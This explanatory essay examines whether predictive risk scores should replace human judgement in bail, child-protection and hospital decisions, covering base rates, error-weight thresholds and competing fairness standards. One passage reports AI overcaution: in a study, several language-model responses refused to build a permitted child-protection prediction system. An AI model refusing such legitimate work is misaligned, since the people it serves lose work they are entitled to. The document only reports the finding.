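# Should predictive systems replace human moral judgement in decisions about harm?

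## What does it mean to let a prediction of harm decide?

A predictive system is a rule, usually fitted to past records, that estimates how likely a future event is in a given case. Many public institutions use such systems to predict harm. Courts score the chance that a defendant will commit a crime while awaiting trial, child-protection offices score the reports they receive, and hospitals score patients for self-harm or for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count that found over 60 per cent of Americans live where courts use risk assessment tools. In most of these settings a person still makes the final decision. The question here is whether the estimate should decide instead, and bail is the easiest case for seeing what that question involves.

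After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge may also demand cash bail, a deposit the person must pay to get out. In the spring of 2014, police in a suburb of Fort Lauderdale, Florida, arrested Brisha Borden, who was 18. She and a friend, Sade Jones, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, tried to ride them, and dropped them when a woman came running. They faced charges of burglary and petty theft over goods worth $80. Borden had four juvenile misdemeanours on her record. A commercial program called COMPAS gave her a high risk score, 8 out of 10. The recommended bail was $0. Judge John Hurley set it at $1,000 each, and they spent two nights in jail.

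Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, looked Borden up two years later and found no new charges. They compared her with Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old with convictions for armed robbery, whom COMPAS had scored 3 after a shoplifting arrest. Prater later broke into a warehouse and was serving eight years in prison. Borden looks like a false positive, meaning a person flagged as dangerous who would have done no harm. Prater looks like a false negative, a person who was not flagged but went on to do harm. The reporters concluded that the algorithm had got the pair "exactly backward", but two cases cannot show that a rule is bad. A score of 8 places Borden in a group whose members reoffend more often than others. Many people in that group never reoffend, and she may have been one of them.

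Nobody can say whether the score affected the decision in her case. Hurley told ProPublica that he did not remember the case or whether the scores had influenced him. He said he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years, and that he looked at the criminal record, the type of crime, ties to the community and missed court dates. Other defendants get less consideration than Borden did. *Triage Score* (2026), a study of a trial in four Utah counties, reports that judges in the state make the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing or any statement from the defendant or a lawyer. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) describes Kentucky judges who decide bail in a few minutes by telephone. A comparison of scores with human judgement has to include these hurried decisions as well as the careful ones.

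### From past records to a score, and from a score to an action

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, does not publish its calculation, so the steps are easier to see in a public tool. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) began with records of 1.5 million cases from about 300 American jurisdictions. Its designers then chose three outcomes that courts had recorded: a missed court hearing, a new arrest during release, and a new arrest for a violent offence. These stand in for flight and crime, which courts care about, but are not quite the same. Finally, the designers used regression, a standard statistical method, to measure how strongly each fact about a defendant was associated with each outcome, and turned those strengths into whole-number points. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) gives the resulting rule.

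| Fact about the defendant | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and defendant is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
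| Prior violent convictions (1–2 / 3 or more) | – | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Missed court in past two years (once / more) | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

Police arrest a hypothetical 20-year-old man for theft while an earlier charge is pending. He has one misdemeanour conviction and missed one court date last year. These facts add up to 7 out of 13 points for a new arrest, 4 out of 7 for missing court, and 2 out of 7 for violence. Court staff convert the first two totals to scores from 1 to 6 and the third to a flag that is either present or absent. Each result corresponds to a frequency in past cases. For example, a leaflet from Fresno County, California, gives an 85 per cent success rate for people who score 2 on the new-arrest scale.

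A risk score has no effect until someone attaches an action to it, usually by setting a threshold above which the institution acts. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist that Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013. It had twelve yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points, including 7 for a case already pending and 1 for lacking a verified means of support. A total of up to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 was moderate, and 14 or more was high. In June 2011 the state legislature recommended that judges set no money bail for low and moderate risk. The recommendation therefore covered a defendant with 13 points but not one with 14, and the only difference between them might be that one had a verified means of support.

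Kentucky's June 2011 reform changed only the instruction to judges. The same answers earned the same points as before. Albright calls the step from predictions to actions a "normative mapping", and many different mappings fit the same prediction. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of judges and the PSA, explains that in counties using the PSA, the court, prosecutors and public defenders together choose which recommendation goes with which scores. How to match them is a moral question that can't be settled by regression.

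### Prediction, decision and moral judgement

A prediction is an estimate of how likely something is. A decision commits an institution to one course, such as release, bail or detention. Moral judgement is deciding what ought to be done in a particular case by weighing the reasons that bear on it. In a bail case, the chance of a new arrest is only one of those reasons. The law presumes the defendant innocent, people can lose their jobs after a few days in jail, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. But a victim may have good reason to be afraid.

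Mark Boessenecker, a California judge who trains other judges in the use of such evidence, told ProPublica that a man who has molested a child every day for a year may score as low risk because he has a job, while a drunk scores as high risk because he is homeless. He thinks the scores are more useful for setting probation conditions than for deciding who belongs in prison.

Moral judgement can also come before the decision. A clerk who reads an action off a table decides the case, but whoever drew up the table had already weighed the moral considerations, for people they would never meet. How much an official still has to weigh depends on how much authority the institution gives the prediction.

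When a prediction is advice, an official may accept, modify or ignore it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of this arrangement in Dane County, Wisconsin. Staff gave the judge a printout with the PSA scores and a recommendation for or against cash bail if the case number was even, and no printout if it was odd. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a slightly updated version of the data. The judge decided against the recommendation in 24.5 per cent of cases with the printout, and differed from what the tool would have recommended in 30.1 per cent of cases without it. The advice seems to have changed about one decision in eighteen. American states have generally made such tools "advisory rather than presumptive or mandatory", according to *Judging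 Risk*, an article in the California Law Review.

Kentucky went further and made the prediction a default that an official must justify departing from, but this default is so easy to set aside that it is hard to distinguish from advice. Under the statute, which FindLaw lists as current to January 2025, the court "shall" release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, though for moderate-risk defendants it must consider extra conditions such as GPS monitoring. In the years after the 2011 reform, a judge who wanted to do otherwise had to give a reason. Albright found that a few words to the court officer by phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. The Intercept (2020) reported that nobody oversees how the state's judges use the scores and that judges face no penalty for ignoring them.

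Under replacement, the prediction decides the outcome. Kentucky also has a version of this for minor cases. According to Darcy's *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (2026), court staff have had to release people of low or moderate risk who face non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanour charges since January 2017. The Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* page adds certain low-grade felonies and confirms that staff release people without contacting a judge. People still decide who qualifies, and they have been tightening the rules. *Pretrial Release Decisions and Outcomes* (Christopher, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2025) lists 2025 court orders that removed two groups from this kind of release, first anyone with a low-grade felony charge and moderate scores for both missed court and new arrest, and then everyone with a low-grade drug felony charge.

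The score can replace a judge only in releasing someone, because a bad score just sends the file to a judge. The Intercept reported that Kentucky legislators also considered a bill that would have required detention for everyone with a high score, but it died in committee. Writers sometimes use the word "replace" loosely. Liu and colleagues write that New Jersey voted in 2017 to replace judges' discretion with an algorithmic assessment. But New Jersey's courts use the PSA, and APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the guide from the organisation that supports the tool, states that it does not replace judicial discretion.

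### When the harm is rare

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people will do serious harm. The base rate, meaning how common the harm is in the group, is 1 per cent. A test correctly flags 80 per cent of the people who will do harm and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. It therefore finds 80 of the 100 dangerous people, misses 20, and flags 990 harmless people. A flagged person's chance of doing harm is 80 in 1,070, or about 7.5 per cent. That is more than seven times the chance for someone picked at random, but about 12 of every 13 flagged people would do no harm.

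The cause is the low base rate. When very few people are dangerous, 10 per cent of the harmless group is more people than 80 per cent of the dangerous group. If *b* is the base rate, the share of flagged people who would do harm is 0.8*b* / (0.8*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*)). The table shows the same test applied to 10,000 people at two further base rates, 5.7 per cent for new violent crime and 27.7 per cent for any new crime, which Imai and colleagues recorded in 1,891 Dane County cases.

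| Base rate | Would do harm | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Share of flagged who would do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 990 | 20 | 7.5% |
| 5.7% | 570 | 456 | 943 | 114 | 33% |
| 27.7% | 2,770 | 2,216 | 723 | 554 | 75% |

Real tools show the same pattern. ProPublica found that 20 per cent of the people in Broward County whom COMPAS marked as likely to commit violent crimes did so within two years. Of those it marked as likely to commit a crime of any kind, 61 per cent did. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, disputes the analysis. In Cook County, Illinois, The Intercept reported that 99 per cent of released defendants whom the PSA had rated high risk were not charged with a new violent crime, almost the same share as among those with lower scores. Judges had chosen whom to release, so the figure is weaker evidence about the defendants they kept in jail.

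Raising the threshold would spare some of the 990 and let more than 20 dangerous people through. Officials feel the two errors very unequally because, as McKay points out, a mistake is visible only after a lenient decision. When a released defendant commits a crime, the judge's error is public, but a harmless person in jail cannot prove that he would have behaved. The harm to the 990 depends on what happens to them once they are flagged. A text message about a court date does them almost no harm, but if they are jailed they may lose their jobs and homes.

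### How the practice arose, and what people dispute

The idea is about a century old. In 1928 the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess used the records of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons to score each man on 21 factors and forecast who would stay out of trouble. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' forecasts with those of statistical rules and found that the rules generally did as well or better. Kentucky's pretrial officers used a point scale in the early years of a programme that began in 1976. American forecasters often included race and nationality until about the 1970s, according to a survey by the law professor Bernard Harcourt that ProPublica cites. In the 1980s legislators turned to mandatory sentences, which left less room for forecasts. Risk scores came back as states struggled to pay for their prisons, and researchers have since moved from checklists to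 machine learning, in which a computer finds the rule in the data with far less guidance. Ben-Michael and colleagues have tested a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, in place of the bail judge.

The oldest dispute is whether prediction is better than human judgement. In Dane County, giving the judge the PSA printout did not make decisions more accurate. The PSA on its own did worse than the judge, largely because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble. Other researchers, using other records, have estimated that using an algorithm could greatly reduce the number of people jailed with no rise in crime. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about which errors to count.

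Even an accurate score might be an illegitimate reason to lock someone up. Kentucky's tool rated Demontez Campbell a moderate risk after a burglary arrest. He could not pay bail of $15,000 and spent six months in jail before pleading guilty. "I felt like I was being convicted before even being convicted," he told The Intercept. The same report found that in some places courts do not give the score to the defendant's lawyer. Supporters reply that judges have always guessed at dangerousness, and that a published formula is at least open to inspection. This reply holds for the PSA but not for COMPAS, whose formula is proprietary.

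The dispute about freedom concerns people whom institutions treat according to a forecast. Paul Zilly stole a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail, but the judge saw his COMPAS scores and gave him two years in prison. The judge later cut this to 18 months, and said he would probably have given that sentence originally without the scores. Zilly, who had been trying to give up methamphetamine with a pastor's help, said the score did not reflect the changes he was making. Nobody can change some of the factors the tools use, such as age or an old conviction. But a probability does not compel anyone, and Borden, who scored 8 out of 10 for risk, stayed out of trouble.

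## Which moral choices are built into a prediction of harm?

Kentucky's legislators decided openly what should follow from a moderate score. Designers make other, less noticed choices earlier, while building the system. They pick a recorded event to stand for the harm. They, or the officials who adopt the system, also decide how bad each kind of error is, whether to ask only how dangerous a person is or also what bail would achieve, and in what sense the results should be fair to different groups. People have to make these choices, though statistics can show what follows from each.

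### The event that stands for the harm

The designers of the PSA predicted recorded arrests because no record lists every crime, and the designers of other criminal risk scores do much the same. In a 2009 study of COMPAS, Northpointe counted a person as a reoffender after a fingerprinted arrest that led to a charge and a court filing. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a new arrest within two years. It leaves out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court, but includes misdemeanours such as driving with an expired licence. A judge who uses such a score to protect the public is also counting the risk of driving with an expired licence against the defendant.

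Arrests are an imperfect sign of crime because police arrest some innocent people and never find many offenders. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova 2017), a study of COMPAS, cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015. Police also look harder in some places than in others, which can tilt predictions against people in the places they watch most. If police caught offenders at the same rate everywhere, the missing cases would make predictions less exact without tilting them against anyone.

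Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences to collect the same record where there are more police. Police are nevertheless more likely to arrest that person again. Adding the neighbourhood to a predictive system therefore makes it better at predicting arrests but can make it worse at predicting crime. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove when this happens and illustrate it with 25,918 felony cases from one large American county. They had to simulate the later offending because nobody has a record of it, so their illustration shows that the effect can occur, but not how large it is. Designers deciding whether to include the neighbourhood are relying on a belief about unrecorded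 crime.

Hospitals record both illness and spending, so researchers can measure the gap between the two. Many American health systems offer extra care to patients with complex needs and use commercial software to find them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used system that predicted each patient's future health costs. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Because Black patients had less access to care, health systems spent less on them, and they looked healthier than they were. Removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. As *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes, these figures come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and the disparity may be smaller or larger elsewhere.

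This result could arise without anyone intending it. Hospitals keep detailed cost data because they bill insurers, and Liu and colleagues see the choice of cost as a natural consequence of how institutions generate data, not a beginner's mistake. An insurer forecasting its spending could reasonably have chosen the same target. It was the wrong target for a programme meant to find the sickest patients, and the software could predict costs very accurately without anyone noticing the problem.

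Designers also choose whose conduct to predict. Liu and colleagues mention researchers who use the same method to estimate the harm that the justice system may do to a person, such as a lengthy sentence. Courts also have records of sentences, but the tools they buy predict what defendants will do.

### How bad each error is

Suppose that everyone agrees on the target, and that a defendant's score *p* is the chance of harm if the court does nothing. The court can set bail or release him without it. Let *C1* be the cost of burdening a harmless person and *C2* the cost of a harm that the court fails to prevent. If the court sets bail, the chance that it burdens a harmless person is 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C1*. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × *C2*. Setting bail is the cheaper course when

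*p* × *C2* > (1 − *p*) × *C1*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C1* / (*C1* + *C2*).

The right-hand side is the threshold. Past records can supply *p* but not *C1* or *C2*, although only the ratio of *C1* to *C2* matters.

A court could set bail for a defendant with a score of 0.3 or release him, depending on how it weighs the two possible errors. If a harm not prevented is four times as bad as burdening a harmless person, the errors have weights of 4 and 1, and the threshold for bail is 0.2. The court sets bail, because the expected loss is 0.7 with bail and 1.2 with release. If burdening a harmless person is ten times as bad as a harm not prevented, the weights are 10 and 1, and the threshold is about 0.91. The court releases him, because the expected loss is 7 with bail and 0.3 with release. The English jurist William Blackstone made the ten-to-one ratio famous in the 1760s, though he was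 writing about punishment for past crimes.

| A harm not prevented, compared with burdening a harmless person | Act above a score of |
|---|---|
| One tenth as bad | 0.91 |
| One third as bad | 0.75 |
| Equally bad | 0.50 |
| Twice as bad | 0.33 |
| 2.6 times as bad | 0.28 |
| 4 times as bad | 0.20 |
| 15 times as bad | 0.06 |

Chouldechova cites estimates for criminal justice that a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. A defendant with a 10 per cent chance of harm would go home under the lowest estimate and face bail under the highest. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) describes a procedure in which stakeholders agree on this ratio and the statistician then moves the threshold to match. If they consider a missed offender twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 0.33.

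The formula can also be used to find the ratio that a threshold implies, even if nobody has discussed one. A cut-off of one half, for instance, treats the two errors as equally bad. In the earlier example of a rare harm, 990 of the 1,070 flagged people were harmless, so detaining the whole flagged group would make sense only if preventing one harm were worth detaining more than 12 harmless people. Some institutions don't consider ratios. A hospital with 200 places on a programme may take the 200 highest scores, so that the threshold depends on its budget. The PSA comes with a widely circulated table that turns scores into recommendations, but according to Liu and colleagues it is unclear how its thresholds were chosen.

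Two numbers cannot represent everything people care about in this decision. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) calls thresholds "value-laden" and points out that detention can do drastic harm to a defendant's family and community, while release puts other people at risk, and also the court if the defendant fails to appear. A decision-maker may also want to be cautious about the worst outcomes, give extra weight to people who are already badly off, or consider what someone deserves. Each of these would change the rule. And because the formula adds up harms across people, a high enough *C2* will justify burdening any number of harmless defendants. Someone who believes that innocent people have a right against such treatment will reject the whole calculation, whatever the ratio.

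### What bail would achieve

The derivation assumed that bail always prevents the harm. The score doesn't support this, because it estimates baseline risk, the chance of harm if the institution does nothing. *Triage Score* (June 2026) sorts defendants by what would happen to them under each decision. Suppose 100 people have a score of 0.3 and divide as follows.

| Group | If released | With bail | Of 100 people |
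|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No rearrest | No rearrest | 65 |
| Backlash | No rearrest | Rearrest | 5 |
| Preventable | Rearrest | No rearrest | 10 |
| Hopeless | Rearrest | Rearrest | 20 |

The score of 0.3 adds together the preventable and hopeless groups. Backlash is possible because a defendant who cannot pay waits in jail, and a person who comes out without a job may be more likely to get into trouble. "Hopeless" means only that bail makes no difference. Someone in that group might do well with drug treatment or a place to live, so the groups would change if the court considered a different measure.

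With a weight of 1 for burdening a harmless person and 4 for a rearrest, the simple rule recommended bail because it assumed bail would stop all 30 rearrests. That would be a gain of 120 against a burden of 70 on the harmless people. In fact bail prevents 10 rearrests and causes 5, a net reduction of 5, worth 20. The burden is still 70, so the court should release everyone in the group. At these weights, bail would need to cut rearrests by 18 per 100 to be worth imposing. The figure of 70 also favours bail, since it leaves out the burden on the other 30 people. *Triage Score* counts the burden on every defendant who gets bail, which makes the total 100.

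Institutions with limited places face the same issue when they decide whom to help. Liu and colleagues contrast targeting baseline risk, where the institution acts if a person's risk without the measure is above a threshold, with targeting the effect, where it acts if the measure would reduce that risk by enough. Suppose a supervision programme has one place and would lower Ann's risk from 30 to 25 per cent and Ben's from 20 to 8. Ann gets the place if the institution targets baseline risk, but Ben gets it if the aim is to prevent as much harm as possible.

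One reason to give the help to Ann is that many people think scarce help should go first to those in most need, even when others would gain more from it. Liu and colleagues quote American guidance on supervised release that supports both approaches. It asks for the least restrictive conditions that reasonably assure court appearance and safety, which depends on the conditions' effects, but it also directs limited resources to the people least likely to succeed. Supervision can backfire, since closer monitoring reveals more technical violations. Liu and colleagues want institutions to state which aim they have, so that people can argue about it.

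*Triage Score* also accounts for regret. Suppose a judge sets bail for two defendants and police arrest neither of them again, but only one would have stayed out of trouble without bail. A score based only on what happened rates both decisions the same. Imai and colleagues add a term for what would have happened otherwise, so that bail can count as worse when it was unnecessary. The user chooses the value of this term, which ranges from 0 to 1 in their illustrations. With two decisions and two outcomes, there are eight scores to assign. With the four decisions open to Utah judges (release, low bail, high bail and detention without bail), there are 64.

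No trial can show which group a particular defendant belongs to, because a judge cannot both release him and set bail. In the example, a trial would show only that rearrests fell from 30 to 25 per 100, and the result would be the same if bail prevented 5 rearrests and caused none. Imai and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring each mark to be the sum of one part for what happened and one for what would have happened under the other decision. They can then estimate the total without knowing how many defendants are in each group. This requirement excludes some moral views. For example, the marks cannot include a special penalty for provoking a crime on top of those for the crime and for the needless bail. When they applied the framework to their Utah data, whether showing judges the PSA counted as an improvement depended on the weights.

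### Fair in which sense

The dispute over COMPAS was at first about race. ProPublica's reporters checked whether 7,214 people in Broward County had reoffended within two years of being scored, counting a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
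| New arrest, among people flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica saw bias in the first two rows. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged. Northpointe, now called equivant, relied on the third row. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company argued that the reporters had used statistics that ignore the two groups' different base rates. Its own standard was predictive parity, which means that a flag is correct equally often in each group. Chouldechova found that COMPAS met this standard and was also roughly calibrated, meaning that people with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate in both groups.

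Both sides had their main comparisons right, but *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the reporters built their data, which raised the overall rate of new arrests in the data from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The figures in the third row are therefore too high, as is the 61 per cent that ProPublica gave for all flagged defendants. The mistake had little effect on the error rates in the first two rows.

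Chouldechova showed that no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied every standard of fairness. Suppose 50 per cent of one group of 1,000 people reoffend, and 30 per cent of another. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people the system flags reoffend, and the system misses 40 per cent of reoffenders. It must then wrongly flag 40 per cent of the people who don't reoffend in the first group, but only about 17 per cent in the second.

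| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would offend | 500 | 300 |
| Offenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Harmless people flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Harmless people in total | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

In group A, the 300 correct flags are 60 per cent of all flags, so there must be 200 wrong ones, spread over 500 harmless people. In group B there are fewer wrong flags and more harmless people to share them. The general rule is

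false positive rate = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − *m*),

where *b* is the base rate, *v* the share of flags that are correct and *m* the share of offenders missed. If *v* and *m* are the same for two groups and *b* is different, the false positive rates have to differ. The conflict goes away only if the base rates are equal or the system never flags a harmless person. In Chouldechova's data the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants.

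When two groups reoffend at different rates, a system generally cannot give both equally reliable flags and equal error rates, and each way of resolving this burdens different people. A designer could keep flags equally reliable and bring the false positive rate for Black defendants down to the white rate. Chouldechova calculates that the system would then miss about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders, up from 28 per cent. Or the designer could set a different threshold for each group. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), lowering the threshold for the group with the lower base rate raises its false positive rate to 26.9 per cent, level with the other group's. This wrongly flags more people in one group without making anyone in the other better off.

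Using different thresholds for two groups also means weighing harms differently for each. By the formula for the threshold, a court that sets bail above 0.2 for one group and above 0.4 for another treats an unprevented harm as four times as bad as burdening a harmless person in the first group, but only one and a half times as bad in the second. This is a strong reason not to use equal false positive rates as a test of fairness, and *Fairness in machine learning* is among the works that reject the test. But the objection assumes that a score of 0.3 means the same danger in both groups. COMPAS was calibrated for arrests. If police are quicker to arrest Black offenders, some of the gap between 51 and 39 per cent reflects policing, and equal scores do not mean equal danger. The hospital software had the same defect, since its scores matched costs well for both races but did not reflect a difference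 in illness.

Each standard addresses a real concern. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes equal error rates as the idea that people who behave the same way should face the same chance of a good or bad decision, whatever their group. Predictive parity matters to officials, who need a flag to mean the same thing for every group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests choosing a standard by how the prediction will be used, with equal false positive rates for detention, equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and calibration for a score that a doctor reads against a single threshold. This advice is sensible but hard to apply when one score has several uses, as when courts use the same pretrial scores both to detain people and to offer them supervised release.

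The consequences also depend on what a flag leads to. Chouldechova considers a court that gives everyone flagged the maximum term and everyone else the minimum. If the terms differed by 12 months, ProPublica's rates would mean that Black defendants who did not reoffend served about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants who did not. If a flag led to help instead, the same gap in flag rates would favour Black defendants. After adjustment for age, sex, charge and criminal record, the odds of a flag were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants who did not reoffend as for white ones.

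A designer can choose how to divide unfairness between standards, but only within limits. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proves that if a system's scores are calibrated overall, its weighted departures from calibration within groups and from the two kinds of balance in errors add up to a fixed total, called the unfairness budget. The designer must also decide which groups to compare. ProPublica found that 47.5 per cent of the women COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of the men. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

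### When a language model sets up the problem

Analysts now ask language models to write the code for predictive systems, so the models make some of the choices. In a randomised study by Anthropic, 92 per cent of expert analysts picked the outcome measure that their AI agent was told to favour. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether language models make one of these choices well without being told how.

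One choice is how to estimate baseline risk, which for a child-protection hotline is the likelihood that a child will come to harm if staff do not investigate. The hotline's records include many children whom staff did investigate and whose families then got services. Some of those children did well because of the investigation. A system trained on all the records will rate similar children as low risk, and staff who follow it will not investigate children whom an investigation would help. One remedy is to train the system only on cases where nobody intervened, which works if those cases are otherwise comparable to the rest.

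Zhang and Coston wrote requests for predictive code in three settings: child protection, hospital care programmes and job training. They varied the guidance in seven steps, from a bare description of the data to a full specification. They sent each version 30 times to 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic and collected 9,240 responses. Another language model graded the code, and one of the researchers checked a sample of its grades. The table gives the share of responses whose code estimated the risk without intervention.

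| | Child protection | Health care | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models tested in August, no guidance | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Five newer models tested in September, no guidance | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Both sets, full specification | 99–100% | 100% | 99–100% |

Zhang and Coston suspect that the job-training figures are higher because economists have written so much about that dataset, which the models may have seen in training. When told in plain words how intervention affects outcomes and how staff will use the predictions, the newer models got 448 of 450 responses right, while the older ones got between 51 and 57 per cent right. In 57 per cent of child-protection responses without guidance, the newer models described the problem in their explanation but did not solve it in the code. Many of these responses included a warning that the predictions reflected past decisions, which would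 help an analyst who read it carefully. Another result was that 44 responses, nearly all from one model, raised ethical concerns and refused to build the child-protection system.

The test used synthetic child-protection and health records, nobody ran the code, and no human analysts did the same task for comparison. "Right" here means right for a goal that Zhang and Coston had fixed in advance, which was to find the people who would fare worst without help. An agency that wanted to find the people who would benefit most would need a different calculation. The full specification worked because a person had already made the choice and written it down. A busy agency that checked only whether the model's predictions matched its records could approve the wrong system.

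### Who does the weighing

Replacing a human judge with a predictive system moves the moral judgement to designers, vendors and committees, who may not realise they are making it. For example, an analyst who chooses cost as the outcome to predict because the billing data are complete helps decide who gets care. Wang and colleagues, cited by Zhang and Coston, argue that developers should bear the burden of justifying such systems.

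Defenders of prediction can reply that judges weigh errors too, but nobody can see the weights they use. A judge who sets bail for a defendant with a 10 per cent chance of harm is acting as if that harm were at least nine times as bad as burdening a harmless person. The judge never has to state this ratio, and a colleague in the next courtroom may be using a ratio of two. A county that publishes its ratio treats defendants with the same score alike. *Triage Score* recommends that decision-makers set the weights themselves to reflect their own values. The defenders' reply is convincing on how to weigh errors, because voters and defence lawyers can dispute a published ratio more easily than a judge's habits.

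Not all predictive systems are open about their moral choices. The COMPAS formula, for example, is secret. The effects of choosing what to predict are harder to see than a ratio of weights. The makers of the hospital software knew that it relied on cost, but it took researchers with access to patients' medical records to show how this affected Black patients. Published weights are also averages. A week in jail does more damage to a single mother with a new job than to many other defendants, and a judge who hears about the job can take it into account. Imai and colleagues note that the weights could vary with a person's circumstances, though they keep them uniform for simplicity. If the weights did vary, someone would have to decide which circumstances count and how much weight to give each.

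A county could also be open about the weights without replacing judges. It could publish a ratio of four to one, print the resulting threshold on the judge's sheet and require judges to give a proper reason for departing from it. Defendants would then know the weights and could still ask a judge to consider what the weights leave out.

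## Do predictive systems foresee harm better than people do?

Printing a threshold on a judge's sheet helps only if the score predicts harm at least as well as the judge does. Researchers have compared formulas with professionals since the 1920s, and the formulas have usually been at least as accurate. The comparison is harder to make in court, and the results there are mixed.

### Professionals against formulas

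*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how Ernest Burgess, the Chicago sociologist who forecast parole outcomes in 1928, tested his forecasts against those of experts. Burgess gave each prisoner one point for every favourable fact on his list of 21. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. He then compared the rule's predictions with those of two prison psychiatrists for 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois Parole Board. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", whereas Burgess used the rule to classify every man, with ten points as the dividing line.

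| | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's rule | 86% | 51% |

The rule did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction. It was still wrong about nearly half the men it marked as likely violators.

In 1954 Paul Meehl asked whether a formula or an experienced professional predicts more accurately when both have the same facts and a short list of possible outcomes. He found about a dozen more studies comparing the two, and the formulas were seldom worse and often much better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, pooled the research on human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of studies, depending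 on the analysis. In Recht's breakdown of the paper's 136 comparisons, the formula led by roughly five percentage points or more in 46 per cent, the two were close in 48 per cent, and the professional was clearly ahead in fewer than 6 per cent. Ægisdóttir and colleagues later found a similar pattern in 48 comparisons, with 10 per cent favouring the professional.

Recht argues that the result follows almost automatically from the way researchers keep score. Suppose that 100 defendants have identical records and that 30 of them will reoffend. A forecaster must give each one a probability *p*. The Brier score, a common way to mark forecasts, charges (*p* − *y*)² for each person, where *y* is 1 if the person reoffends and 0 if not, so a lower average is better. If a share *q* of the group reoffends and everyone gets the same forecast, the average charge is

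*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. A formula that gives everyone 0.3 therefore scores 0.21. Now suppose a judge has hunches, and gives half of the defendants 0.1 and the other half 0.5. If the hunches have nothing to do with what happens, the judge scores 0.25, which is worse than the formula. If the hunches are right, so that 10 per cent of one half and 50 per cent of the other reoffend, the judge scores 0.17 and wins.

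A professional can beat a well-made formula only by noticing something the record leaves out. In Meehl's example, a table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but a clinician knows that he has just broken his leg. Meehl accepted that clinicians sometimes notice broken legs, but he replied that anyone can count how often they are right when they claim an exception, and ignore them if the table does better. This is why he wrote that "always the actuary will have the final word". The pooled studies suggest that professionals' hunches are often closer to the 0.25 than to the 0.17.

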